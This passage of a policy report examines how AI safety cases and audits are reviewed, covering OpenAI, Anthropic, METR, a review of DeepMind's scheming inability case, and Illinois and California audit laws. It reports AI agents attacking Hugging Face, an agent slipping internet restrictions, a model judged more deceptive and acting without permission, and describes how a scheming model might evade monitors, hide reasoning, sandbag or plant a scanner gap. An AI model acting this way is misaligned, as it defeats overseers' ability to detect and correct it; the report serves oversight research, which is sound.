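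| Part of the guidance | How stable it is | What should trigger a revision |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the argument, from top claim to test results | Stable for inability arguments | Models in the class start to depend on safeguards |
| The duty to justify the tasks, comparisons and test methods | Stable | None needed beyond a periodic review |
| The list of risk models | Changes occasionally | Someone identifies a new kind of attack or attacker |
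| The test tasks | Changes often | Models complete nearly all the hardest tasks, or the answers leak |
| The tools and token limit used in testing | Changes often | Better tools or a higher limit substantially raise scores |
| The passing score | Changes with the evidence | A study finds that models help people more than the tasks predicted |

A publisher could put the stable parts in a main document and the rest in an annex that it can replace quickly. It would still have to decide how much testing each trigger requires. AISI has piloted a system that starts with quick automated tests, which give results in one or two weeks, and moves to more intensive tests if those results are worrying. The most thorough tests can take several weeks. This saves effort, but AISI does not yet know how often the quick tests miss a danger that the thorough ones would find.

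## Developers' safety cases and an outside review of one

Until a regulator sets thresholds for arguments like the one in AISI's cyber template, each developer of frontier models decides for itself how much evidence of safety is enough. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what a safety argument should contain and who in the company must approve it. Outside reviewers have examined a few finished arguments, including one that Google DeepMind published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

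### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for succeeding. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" because it expects that one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult to make for an AI model.

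Regulators such as the FDA and the Chinese authorities focus on products about to go on sale or already in use. OpenAI had reason to start earlier, because a review just before release would have come too late to prevent its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, check the training data, and attack their own sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) to find gaps. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised incriminating thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them down, and the people monitoring it would lose a source of evidence.

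A reviewer could check many of these safeguards by inspecting the company's systems. The guidelines are less definite about numbers. For example, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that would block training, but each developer has to choose its own.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case and to each have a veto. If three managers each had a 70% chance of noticing a serious flaw and judged independently, at least one would notice it about 97% of the time. But they work for the same company and read the same document, so they are likely to miss the same things. OpenAI also suggests that performance reviews hold the managers in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case, which would give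 them a personal reason to take it seriously.

By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's management can reject the group's recommendations, so the final decision stays inside the company.

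### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company identifies ways its models could cause a catastrophe, presents its test results and safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and disclose where it departed from the safeguards in the previous report.

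Anthropic's experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

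The policy also includes brief guidance for outside reviewers, who consider whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claim, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also judge whether the company was right to remove what it did from the public version. Much like the insurance examiners' exhibits, the guidance lists areas to review but sets no acceptance criteria.

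Anthropic hopes to make outside review a regular practice but calls it an experiment. Its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

Readers found this definition ambiguous. According to a log kept by Anthropic (2026), it could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI systems improve or the productivity of researchers. The two can differ a lot because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers who work twice as fast may not improve their models twice as fast. Two evaluators could therefore have reached opposite findings about the same model. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate at which AI systems improve.

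### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first, a pilot in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 after reading an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published a review of each version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

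The review of May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its first Risk Report that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". These faults matter in a small survey. For example, if 20 people answered and none said yes, the true share could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). METR also pointed out that the argument had missed the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

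METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was low, but probably would have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. METR could record both its agreement and its view that the report had not shown the risk to be low, because Anthropic's list treats disagreement with the claims and the quality of the reasoning as separate subjects.

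METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the support inadequate, even allowing for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The criticism had no automatic consequence because, under the policy, the company's executives decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, whatever the reviewer finds. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, by which time the model may already be in use.

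Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the Risk Report of August 2026, thezvi writes that the Trust did not request one for that report.

### Should developers write their own criteria?

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal* in reporting that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would continue a task without asking permission. An outsider could not have run those tests without the company's help. People who work with a model every day are also more likely to know which tests have become too easy or reward the wrong behaviour.

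Developers can also change their criteria quickly. In August, the month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all work on its Astra and cyber models, and kept many workloads paused until they met those requirements. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The guidelines followed in September, about 11 weeks after the attack. Anthropic corrected its ambiguous threshold in five weeks and had reached version 3.4 of its policy by 8 July. The EU, by contrast, plans to review its Code every two years.

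The quick response to the July attack did not prevent another incident. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. Still, a regulator that took two years to respond to the July attack would probably not have done better.

The main objection is that a developer can change its own pass mark. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 is the clearest example. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Under version 3.0, a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained became a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It commits itself to delaying development in only two situations:

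- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it lacks a strong argument. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good as theirs.

If Anthropic cannot make a strong argument that a highly capable model is safe, the policy still does not oblige it to wait when a careless competitor has an equally capable model. It would have to wait if that competitor vanished or became careful, even though Anthropic's model and the evidence for its safety would be the same. Version 3.1 makes clear that the company may pause in any of these cases, but a reviewer could not fault it for going ahead while the careless competitor remained.

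Anthropic's reason is that the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. That may be right, and a company that fell behind might also lose its ability to do useful safety research. This argument bears on whether to accept a risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. OpenAI has a similar provision. AiNews quotes the company as saying "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

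An earlier, smaller change was just as awkward. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, and probably only Anthropic could know whether it was true, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would give the same explanation.

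*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends the 2026 rewrite on the grounds that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. It welcomes the new reports, though they still depend largely on Anthropic's own account of itself, and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Regulators also relax their rules, as the overhaul of the NRC shows, but the NRC published its proposed licensing rule and had to consider comments before adopting a final version. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the public may not see them until the day they take effect.

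Anthropic's policy has also become less specific. Anthropic began with lists of required safeguards, found them "overly rigid", and now mostly asks for strong arguments. Clymer and colleagues wanted the opposite change, from soft guidelines to pass/fail standards. Anthropic's approach makes sense while tests keep changing, but a reviewer has to decide what makes an argument strong, just as the EU's AI Office has to decide what is "appropriate".

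The rewrite improved the criteria by giving outsiders more information about Anthropic's evidence, but weakened them by giving the company more freedom to proceed when that evidence is poor. Developers are well placed to say which tests and records a reviewer should see, but they have a conflict of interest in deciding how much risk is acceptable, because a stricter limit loses them money and ground to competitors.

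Both companies have acknowledged part of this problem. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI has argued that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide capability limits that developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

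OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A common limit would do little for consistency if each company measured for itself how close it was to that limit.

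### The review of Google DeepMind's case

DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The company wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way when employees used it internally. It argued that a misaligned model would need both enough stealth to escape oversight, matching the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, such as an understanding of where it is running and how people monitor it. DeepMind then argued from tests that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

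A team of six examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each member spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. The paper's main text reports no reply from DeepMind to the findings.

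The team used a method called Assurance 2.0, which lays out a safety case much as the cyber template does and has the reviewer look for defeaters, with the aim of leaving no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, helped create the method. His involvement may have made the team more inclined to count departures from the method's format as faults.

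The members first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, listed ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the tendency of a safety case's writers to look for evidence in its favour.

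#### What the case left undefined

DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", and DeepMind had elsewhere left the exact threshold to society. Drawing on a New York law and a British government scale, the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. An accident that killed 300 people would therefore count as severe in the review, but not under Buhl and colleagues' objective, which starts at 1,000 deaths. Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk without giving a number.

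It was also unclear which system the case covered. DeepMind had mainly tested the language model, but employees might use it with tools, memory and software that breaks a job into steps. The reviewers drew their own diagram with 11 components, and the tests covered one of them. The other components matter because they can supply abilities the model lacks. A model that knows little about its surroundings can learn more from its instructions, stored notes and tool results. Software can also chain together small actions that don't look suspicious individually.

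The deployment setting was just as vague. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in a Google-wide deployment could affect billions of people. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

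DeepMind expected the case to remain valid for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end this period early. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because companies are trying to build some of the abilities that could undermine the case. For example, an assistant is more useful if it understands its situation and plans well, but these abilities also bring it closer to invalidating the argument.

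#### Counter-examples to a central premise

DeepMind's claim about stealth depends on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to commit sabotage. The reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm without such skill.

They found two main examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. In each case one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it, and reached a system with a great deal of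 power.

Both examples weaken the premise, but only the CrowdStrike outage counts as severe harm by the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital's loss was below their $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate sabotage. But it wrote more broadly that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A scheming model might need to get only one harmful change past its overseers, and if they can miss an accidental error, they can probably miss a deliberate one that looks the same.

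The reviewers also described a slower route. A model that helps write safety software could insert a rule that makes a scanner skip certain files, and a more capable model could exploit the gap months later. Even a well-behaved model could create a similar weakness if employees relied on it so much that they no longer understood their own systems.

The argument assumes that human oversight works, so it is not purely an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control arguments, which rely on measures that would stop a capable model from causing harm. A reviewer who accepted the "inability" label might never check the oversight, even though the conclusion depends on it.

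#### How much the tests showed

The reviewers considered DeepMind's tests moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's case and two weakly counted against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The tests of situational awareness recorded whether a model did something, such as change a configuration file. A model that understood its situation but chose not to act would have scored the same as one that understood nothing, and DeepMind had not shown that Gemini was trying its best.

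The reviewers' strictest objection applies to almost any test of this kind. They note that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion independent tests without a failure. For Clymer and colleagues' example of a 0.1% failure probability, about 3,000 tests would be enough, but only if each one resembled real use. No frontier developer could meet the stricter standard today, so a reviewer who insisted on it would reject every inability argument that relied mainly on tests.

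Two team members tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The exercise helped them think, but they did not find its output useful because the probabilities were too subjective. The team reported its judgements in words instead.

The reviewers did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully. As in METR's May review, they criticized the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion was wrong. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said the argument's gaps reflected the state of the field.

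One team reviewed one case, so the study does not measure how much reviewers agree. A second team might have accepted the premise about stealth or chosen a different threshold for harm. The more experienced members identified more of the problems on their first reading, which hints that individual reviewers would differ. The team had each member's initial doubts in writing and could have counted how many the members had in common, but the paper does not include that count.

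### A specimen review plan for inability arguments

The plan below is illustrative, and no regulator or company has adopted it. It arranges the reviewers' recommendations under the six headings of the NRC's 1996 draft, with some additions from METR's work and AISI's cyber template. Where "no accepted threshold" appears, the evaluator would have to set a figure before the review, and another evaluator could reasonably choose a different one.

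#### 1. Areas of review

The reviewer examines an argument that a named version of a model lacks the ability to cause a specified harm in a specified setting. The review covers the model and everything attached to it, the people who use and oversee it, the possible routes to harm, and the tests. It also covers any oversight or other safeguards that the argument relies on.

#### 2. Acceptance criteria

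| Topic | The reviewer accepts the evidence if | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The developer defines the harm by its scale and explains why the case omits lesser harms | No accepted threshold |
| System and setting | The developer lists the components, tools, users, permissions and overseers | None needed |
| Premises | The developer justifies each claim about what the harm requires, and answers known counter-examples | No accepted threshold for how strong the justification must be |
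| Test conditions | Testers gave the model at least the tools and memory it will have in use | None needed |
| Test scores | Scores fall short of the danger level by a margin that the developer fixed before testing | No accepted threshold for the danger level or the margin |
| Hidden ability | The developer tried to draw out the model's full ability and looked for deliberate underperformance | No accepted threshold, and no reliable method |
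| Remaining doubts | The developer estimates the risk from each unresolved doubt and explains why it is acceptable | No accepted threshold |
| Period of validity | The developer gives an expiry date and measurable conditions that would end the period sooner | No accepted length |

#### 3. Review procedures

1. Check that the file states the decision it supports, the harm, the system, the setting and the period. If anything is missing, request it before going further.
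2. Have each reviewer read the case alone and record doubts before the team meets.
3. List possible routes to harm before reading the developer's list, then compare the two.
4. Search for counter-examples to each premise.
5. Read a random sample of test transcripts and rerun some of the tests with different prompts. There is no accepted sample size.
6. Write the best case against the developer's conclusion and give the developer time to answer it.

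#### 4. Evaluation findings

The reviewer reports separately on whether the file supports its conclusion and whether they believe that conclusion given all the evidence. In the report, the reviewer also identifies the weakest claim and includes any figure they had to choose, any disagreement within the team, and the developer's reply.

#### 5. Implementation

The plan applies when a developer uses an inability argument to justify further training, internal use or release. A developer may use another method if it explains the difference. The publisher re-examines the plan within a year, or sooner if models complete nearly all the hardest test tasks or researchers find a better way to draw out models' abilities.

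#### 6. References

The reviewer works from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the questions for outside reviewers in Anthropic's policy, METR's May 2026 review, and the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

#### Applying the plan to the Gemini case

A reviewer following this plan would have stopped at the first step of reviewing DeepMind's case to ask what "severe harm" and "internal deployment" meant. The actual reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and requested the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information DeepMind may already have had.

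Time would still be a problem. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks put in 78 working days, or 13 days each. Working full time, they could finish within the 30 days Anthropic allows its outside reviewers, but that covers only one round of review. If the developer answered the objections with new tests, the reviewers would have to examine those too, perhaps while the company was preparing its next model.

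## Audit laws in California and Illinois

METR could review Anthropic's reports only because Anthropic shared them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. None of the three laws specifies what evidence of a model's safety is sufficient.

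| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Auditors who want the state to designate them as "independent verification organisations" | Anyone who audits the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law |
| Who writes the audit criteria | The auditor, guided by unnamed "generally accepted" standards | Each applicant proposes its own methods | The auditor, using recognised standards where they exist |
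| Who sees the result | The public and state officials, with redactions | No rule for individual assessments | The audited company |
| What follows a bad result | No automatic penalty, but the attorney general may sue over the violation itself | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the frontier laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

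The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's initial threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A trillion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the Illinois threshold. The audit requirement also depends on revenue, so a start-up with an equally capable model but only $400 million in revenue would not need an audit.

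A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the risks of using models internally. It must also publish a report on each new model and regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessments of risk from internal use. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties. The required audit does not directly cover the duty to report serious incidents, which is in a separate section of the Act.

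The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

### Seven choices in one audit

Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue has one large model on public release and a stronger one that only its staff use. In its framework, it promises to run a cyber test before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. It also promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of the test tasks, and requires the head of safety to approve each new use. The auditor it hires in 2028 would have to choose a criterion at seven points:

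1. **Which standards to follow.** The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but names none. An accounting firm might use its profession's standards, which cover how to gather and report evidence but not how to test a model. A specialist evaluator might use its own methods.
2. **How much to examine.** Suppose the company approved 200 internal uses of its models and skipped the head of safety in ten of them. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 34% chance of missing all ten. With 60, the chance falls to about 3%.
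3. **How much the framework must explain.** The company has to describe how it defines its thresholds. One auditor might accept a single paragraph, while another might want the reasons for choosing half of the tasks.
4. **Whether the company ran the test it promised.** If the testers gave the model no hacking tools, one auditor might decide that the company kept its promise. Another might decide that the company never really assessed what the model could do.
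5. **When a deviation is material.** The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied". The company followed its procedure 95% of the time, but one of the ten omissions might have involved the stronger model.
6. **Whether senior staff have enough power.** The auditor must assess the "designation and empowerment" of the people responsible for compliance. If the head of safety opposed two releases and the chief executive overruled both objections, the auditor has to decide whether the head of safety was empowered.
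7. **Whether public statements were reasonable.** The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. If the company called the risk "very low", the auditor must decide how much evidence it needed to say so.

An auditor could complete the first six without judging whether the models are safe, because the company wrote the framework that the auditor checks. If the company had promised extra safeguards only for models that solve at least 90% of the tasks, the framework would require none for a model that solved 80%, and the auditor could correctly report full compliance.

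The seventh choice is harder to make without examining the safety evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low but thought Anthropic's report had not shown this. An Illinois auditor who reached the same view would have to decide whether Anthropic's statement was "reasonable", and the Act does not explain how to decide that.

### After a bad report

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. State officials can request the report, but the Act gives them access only "with redactions". The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records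 requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports in another way.

An unfavorable audit report does not itself trigger a penalty or require the company to withdraw its model. To seek a penalty, the attorney general would have to sue over the underlying violation, such as the company's failure to follow its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

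A company can face a penalty for breaking a promise in its framework, so it has a reason to promise less. It may also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Published criteria for an adequate framework would make both harder, but the Act does not require any agency to write them. From 2029, the emergency management agency must recommend any needed updates to the Act each year, so it could propose that requirement.

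### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 defines a covered audit broadly enough to include audits of hiring tools as well as frontier models (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits.

To register, an auditor files a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and explains any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The state publishes this document, except for trade secrets. Companies could therefore compare auditors' methods before hiring one, and so could outsiders. In effect, each auditor would publish some review guidance, though the law does not require it to include acceptance criteria.

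Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Their reports must describe the limits of the audit, including any evidence they could not obtain. The report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, but the law sets no penalty for a company that does badly in an audit. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting several of the requirements.

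SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the registry, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. California's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use, and the agency publishes its criteria for judging them. California will therefore publish guidance on reviewing auditors, but not on reviewing AI systems.

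No company has to hire one of these organisations. Some may do so because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

A June draft of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). For each standard, the commission would have identified the "category, use case, or type" of system it applied to. It would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. The advanced standards would have included criteria for judging a developer's safeguards and whether the remaining risk was appropriate for the system's purpose. The commission would have reviewed every standard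 at least once a year.

This was the closest either state came to issuing review guidance for specific types of AI system. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed the commission and the duty to write these standards before passing the bill. Technology trade associations had opposed the June draft, but it is unclear whether their opposition caused the change. The final law still requires regular reviews, but only of the requirements and criteria for auditors, and it does not specify how often.

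### The expert group's advice

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. It must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for expert advice on stronger laws, due within two months.

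One idea in the order was to place a verification organisation inside each frontier developer's labs to conduct regular audits. Another was to verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments against whatever standards a verification organisation considered adequate, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The four experts, former White House chief digital officer Jason Goldman and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, gave the state a larger role in recommendations released on 18 November. They proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. They also called for independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). An auditor could then check the company in the Illinois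 example against the state's standards as well as its own promises.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also recommended that California license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Officials would be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency if its developer refused to act. It is unclear whether the group endorsed placing evaluators inside labs. The governor's announcement calls for verification at every stage but does not mention where the evaluators would work.

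These are proposals, and most would need new legislation. The announcement does not include the standards or specify whether they would differ between types of system, such as coding agents and companion chatbots. A single baseline for all types would probably be vague.

### Who pays the evaluator

Illinois and California both let a company pay its own auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR likewise described "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with AI labs.

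Rules on fees only partly address an auditor's interest in being hired again. In Illinois, a company cannot pay its auditor more for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing their own work, from seeking a job with the company during the audit, and from auditing work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. These restrictions do not remove the auditor's interest in being rehired either.

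Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Vague criteria make this easier. In the Illinois example, the company could ask three firms how they interpret "material deviation" and hire the most lenient one.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They asked developers to rely on evaluators who control what they publish and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also asked developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Comparing two groups' findings on the same model would also show how consistent their judgements were. Neither California nor Illinois requires two evaluators to examine the same model,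 and the EU's rules on evaluators' independence don't either.

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The California experts want the state to consider assigning evaluations itself. Either change would give auditors more freedom to criticise, and assignment would prevent companies from choosing a lenient auditor. But a company might still get a strict auditor one year and a lenient one the next, so its result could change even if its practices did not.

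### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at higher levels rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of its operations:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
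| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about what the company says | More than at AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions, with a full view of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

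The access an auditor needs depends on the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff.

Suppose the company in the Illinois example reports that its model solved 30% of the cyber tasks. An auditor at AAL-1 might largely accept the company's account of the test. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the logs and question the testers. At AAL-4, the auditor could be confident that nobody had hidden a higher score. A higher level would make the auditor surer that the score was 30%, but it would not establish whether 30% was low enough.

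The levels are not specific to a type of system either. An auditor could examine both a coding agent and a companion chatbot at AAL-2, but would need to look for break-ins when auditing the coding agent and for users' emotional dependence when auditing the chatbot.

*Frontier AI Auditing* leaves much of this to the auditors, who should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This stops a developer from choosing tests that its model will pass, but two auditors at the same level could still choose different tests. The paper also recommends a body to oversee auditors, like the one for auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The levels themselves do not include criteria for each system class, but such a body could write them.

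Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. They know what current audits can achieve, but their employers might gain work if audits became compulsory.

Illinois does not require audits to meet a particular level. Its rules on access might support an audit at about AAL-2, but an auditor could arguably comply while relying mostly on the company's documents. Legislators could require a minimum level even before researchers agree on the right tests. That would make audits more comparable in depth but leave most of the seven choices open.

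### Whether to wait for better methods

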